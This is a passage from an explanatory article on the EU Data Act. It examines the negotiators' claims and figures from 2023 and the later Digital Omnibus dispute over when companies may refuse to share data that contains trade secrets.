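
Del Castillo's draft would have banned third parties from exploiting any gap in a data holder's technical protection, but the agreed text bans this only for "evident" gaps, as the Commission had proposed. The negotiators also dropped her description of the EU as a leader in industrial software and robotics, which Parliament had adopted.

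## How the negotiators described the law and what has happened since

On the night of the agreement, del Castillo called the Data Act "a game-changer". She said data on how industrial equipment works would help factories, farms and construction companies improve their operating cycles, production lines and supply chains. The EPP Group's *Negotiation breakthrough on game-changing data law* (2023) also quotes her as saying that sovereignty was "very much about our capacity to compete and innovate". Euronews (2023) presented sovereignty more defensively, linking the law's limits on data transfers outside the EU to worries about surveillance and commercial espionage.

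In its press release, which appears in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Better access to and use of data*, Parliament repeated her industrial examples but left out the passage on sovereignty. It focused more on consumers, for whom the law was meant to make repairs and after-sales services cheaper. It also expected new services to develop, particularly in artificial intelligence, because training algorithms requires vast amounts of data.

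Erik Slottner, Sweden's minister for public administration, spoke for the Council. In the statement that IEU Monitoring (2023) reproduces, he said the law would contribute to an internal market for data and let data flow freely within the EU and across sectors. He named no industry and gave no example of who would use the data.

The European Commission put fairness first and wanted everyone to share the benefits of the digital revolution. It pointed to protection against unfair contract terms and to a more competitive cloud market, which del Castillo did not mention in her statement. Commissioner Breton promised a data economy that would be open "but on our European conditions".

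Together, Slottner's statement and the releases from Parliament, the EPP and the Commission described the new right to data, but none mentioned its most disputed exception, that companies could now sometimes refuse to disclose trade secrets. The Commission said only that trade secrets would "remain protected".

Parliament also described its gains favourably. It said MEPs had secured a clear definition of trade secrets to prevent leaks and unlawful transfers, but the EU had already defined the term in 2016, and a definition alone does not prevent leaks. It also credited MEPs with securing a single point of contact for businesses, which was all that remained of the single enforcement authority they had wanted.

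Del Castillo's boldest claim was that the law would give easy access to "an almost infinite amount of high-quality data". That was an exaggeration, because the negotiators limited which data the law covers. She had written more cautiously in her article for *The European Files* that the law could be a game-changer "if it can create" such access. She kept that condition in her plenary speech of 14 March 2023, but the EPP's press release of the same day quotes her without it.

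### "Who owns this data"

In its June release, the EPP Group said the law would provide legal certainty on "who owns this data". It had used almost the same phrase in March, in *European Parliament approves EPP-led data law* (2023). Those were the group's words. Del Castillo described the law more accurately in the March release, saying that users must have access to the data their products generate and be able to share them.

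The Data Act does not make anyone the owner of machine data. An owner can normally decide who else may use a thing, but neither the maker nor the user of a machine has that power over its data. For example, a tractor maker needs the farmer's agreement to use the tractor's non-personal readings, and the farmer may not use them to build a rival tractor. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament and Council Release Agreed Text on Data Act* accordingly describes the agreed text in terms of duties to share data.

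Some members of Parliament would have preferred that people own their data. In the March debate, according to the European Parliament's record, Kim Van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said the data people produce should be theirs. Francesca Donato, an Italian member without a group, complained that legislators had first meant to have individuals own their data and then gone in the opposite direction. The Commission avoided the word "ownership" in its June release and said the law clarified "who can create value from data and under which conditions".

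### The speech of March 2023 and its figures

Del Castillo opened the March debate with an economic case for the bill. She said Europe's share of global manufacturing exports had fallen by nearly 7% since 2004, but that its manufacturers were still in an outstanding position and needed better tools. Industrial investment was more dynamic in the United States, she said, and the Inflation Reduction Act, a package of subsidies for clean technology, would put Europe at a further disadvantage. She also said the development of cloud computing, big data, artificial intelligence and quantum technology was "inextricably linked" to the availability of data.

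She did not mention trade secrets, which divided the speakers after her. At the end of the debate she said that users, start-ups, small companies and large ones would all benefit. Some large companies had reason to doubt that, because the law would require them to help independent repairers compete with the companies' own service departments.

She used three figures:

- **80%** of industrial data is underused.
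- **EUR 270 billion** of additional GDP would result from the law by 2028.
- **EUR 11 trillion** is the most that IT services could be worth worldwide by 2030.

Del Castillo attributed the first figure to the Commission. Other speakers and Parliament's press office changed its meaning from underused data to unused data. A manufacturer that looks at its engine readings only when a tractor breaks down, for example, underuses them but still uses them. Angelika Niebler and Henna Virkkunen, both of the EPP, told the plenary that 80% of industrial data is never used. The press office wrote the same in June and again that November in *Parliament backs plans for better access to, and use of, data*, its release on the final vote. Kumpula-Natri was more cautious and spoke of "some estimates".

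None of them explained how the 80% was measured or what counted as industrial data. Even if the figure is right, it is a poor guide to how much the unused data are worth. A sensor may record the same temperature every second for a month, and little is lost if most of those readings are ignored. The figure also includes both data that go unused because the manufacturer withholds them, a practice the law can change, and data that nobody wants.

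The Commission had published the EUR 270 billion forecast with its proposal in February 2022, so the forecast could not reflect Parliament's amendments, the right of refusal or the longer preparation time that the negotiators later agreed. The promised gain equals roughly 1.7% of the EU's 2022 GDP of about EUR 16 trillion. Del Castillo did not say whether the sum was a yearly gain or a total over several years.

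Alin Mituța, Renew's shadow rapporteur, said that Europe could gain almost EUR 300 billion and more than two million jobs if users and companies could exploit the full potential of their data. That is a best case, whereas del Castillo said the regulation "is expected to create" a similar sum. Her claim is stronger because a right to obtain data does not ensure that people will use it profitably.

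Del Castillo cited the EUR 11 trillion figure to show how much was at stake. It is an upper limit for a worldwide market, not a forecast for the Data Act. The official record quotes her as saying "IT services", but she may have meant the Internet of Things, the network of connected products, which she had just been talking about.

### From the agreement to the first year of application

Two days after the deal, Table.Media reported mixed reactions and said manufacturers feared that sharing the data their machines generate would expose their trade secrets. The new right to refuse had not reassured them, perhaps because they would have to justify every refusal.

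The law began to apply on 12 September 2025. On 20 November, the Commission sent the Council a proposal to amend it. Manufacturers had hardly begun to answer requests by then, and the rules on designing new products for easy access to data would not apply for almost ten months. The Commission had not prepared an impact assessment, and many governments complained about this during the negotiations, mainly because of the proposed changes to data protection law.

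Evidence on how the refusal rule works in practice has played little part in the debate. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), in which the Council's secretariat asked ambassadors that June whether to change the rule, gave no figures on how often companies had refused requests, how many users had complained or what national authorities had decided. The forecast of EUR 270 billion is also hard to check. National accounts do not show how much a single law adds to GDP, so economists would have to estimate how the economy would have grown without it.

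### The Digital Omnibus

The November 2025 proposal is known as the Digital Omnibus because it amends several laws at once, including the GDPR and the rules on cookies. It would also merge the EU's data legislation from five acts into two, the GDPR and an enlarged Data Act. The Commission presented it as a simplification that would cut companies' costs without lowering protection. Changes to the AI Act are in a separate omnibus, which Parliament approved in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026) and which is already in force. The Data Act changes are still under negotiation.

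The Commission proposed a second ground for refusing to disclose trade secrets, in addition to the one agreed in 2023. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, explains that a company could refuse if it demonstrated a high risk that someone subject to the laws of a non-EU country with weaker protection would unlawfully acquire, use or disclose the secret. The same would apply if the country had good laws but did not enforce them.

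Today, the tractor maker that does not want to hand over gearbox readings can cite weak protection abroad only to support its argument that disclosure would cause it serious damage. Under the second ground, the risk of a leak to a country with weak protection would be enough, and the maker would not have to prove how much it stood to lose. It might then refuse the readings to an independent repairer in the EU whose parent company is in that country, even if the repairer accepted every safeguard.

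The omnibus would also affect cloud customers. The 2023 law mentions only in a recital that providers and customers may agree on proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, notes that the amendment would move this into the binding text and give providers a firmer basis for enforcing the penalties. This is in tension with the Commission's promise in 2023 that customers would be free to switch.

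### Governments reopen the dispute over refusal

Pisonero Hernández reported in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* (Agence Europe, June 2026) that Germany, France, Spain, Italy, Portugal and Austria wanted stronger protection for trade secrets than the Commission's change offered. France and Germany had also complained about trade secret protection on the eve of the 2023 deal.

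The governments in favour of change had two demands, which the Council of the EU set out for the ambassadors. They wanted companies to be able to refuse in more cases, because they considered it too bureaucratic to demonstrate the likely damage each time. They also wanted companies to stop having to notify the national authority automatically when they refuse. That notification is how an authority learns of a refusal when the user does not complain, and a farmer in a hurry to have a tractor repaired may well go to the manufacturer's workshop instead of complaining.

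The ambassadors discussed the question on 8 June and asked for more protection. Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, then eased the conditions for refusal, as it explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The presidency turned down a longer list of German proposals because many would reopen the substance of the Data Act and other data laws, which the omnibus was only supposed to simplify.

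Czechia objected even to the limited change. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026), a collection of governments' comments, it wrote that the new text would make the exemptions "widely applicable" and so undermine the main principles of the Data Act. It preferred the version of 29 May and said that the Netherlands, Belgium, Malta and Greece did too. When Czechia held the Council presidency in 2022, its draft barred such refusals, so its position has been fairly consistent. Germany acknowledged that Cyprus had taken up German ideas on trade secrets, which Germany called a "handbrake mechanism", but rejected the text as a whole.

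Industry groups asked for much more. In a position paper published in June, SP ČR (2026), the Czech confederation of industry, called for trade secrets to be completely excluded from the Data Act, both within the EU and for transfers abroad. It accepted that the Council's draft improved on the Commission's but objected that companies would still have to prove economic harm case by case. Full exclusion would remove that burden, but it would also let a manufacturer withhold data simply by classifying them as secret, which del Castillo's draft had tried to prevent in 2022.

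EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, attacked the omnibus from the other side. It argued in April that the proposal "rewires core parts" of the EU's data system and weakens protections in the name of simplification, which makes it more than a technical clean-up. If legislators went ahead, EDRi wanted them to preserve users' control and fair competition. Its objection is broader than the dispute over trade secrets, but the second ground for refusal is a good example, because it would give companies another defence without giving users anything in return.

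### Where the negotiations stand

The Council had planned to settle its position by the end of June. It took the item off the agenda after Germany, Czechia and six other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an account by AAVIT, a Czech industry association that had campaigned against the text. The eight countries did not all agree on how to change the Data Act, since Czechia and Germany wanted opposite things on trade secrets.

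Ireland took over the presidency of the Council of the EU in July and announced an agreement on 21 October in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) lists the protection of trade secrets among the main features of the Council's position, but the German objections it reports concern cookies. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister for European affairs, said the changes would simplify the rules "while maintaining established policy goals".

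Parliament has not yet adopted its own position. ITRE shares the work with LIBE, the civil liberties committee. Their joint draft report of June 2026 would add provisions on the oversight of the Data Act, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In October, Rudl expected Parliament to reach a position in February 2027, although the EU's heads of government had asked in March for a final agreement by the end of 2026.

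Even February now looks uncertain. In December 2026 Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of divisions within the EPP, del Castillo's own group. Trilogues cannot start until Parliament has a position, and the 2023 refusal rule remains in force.
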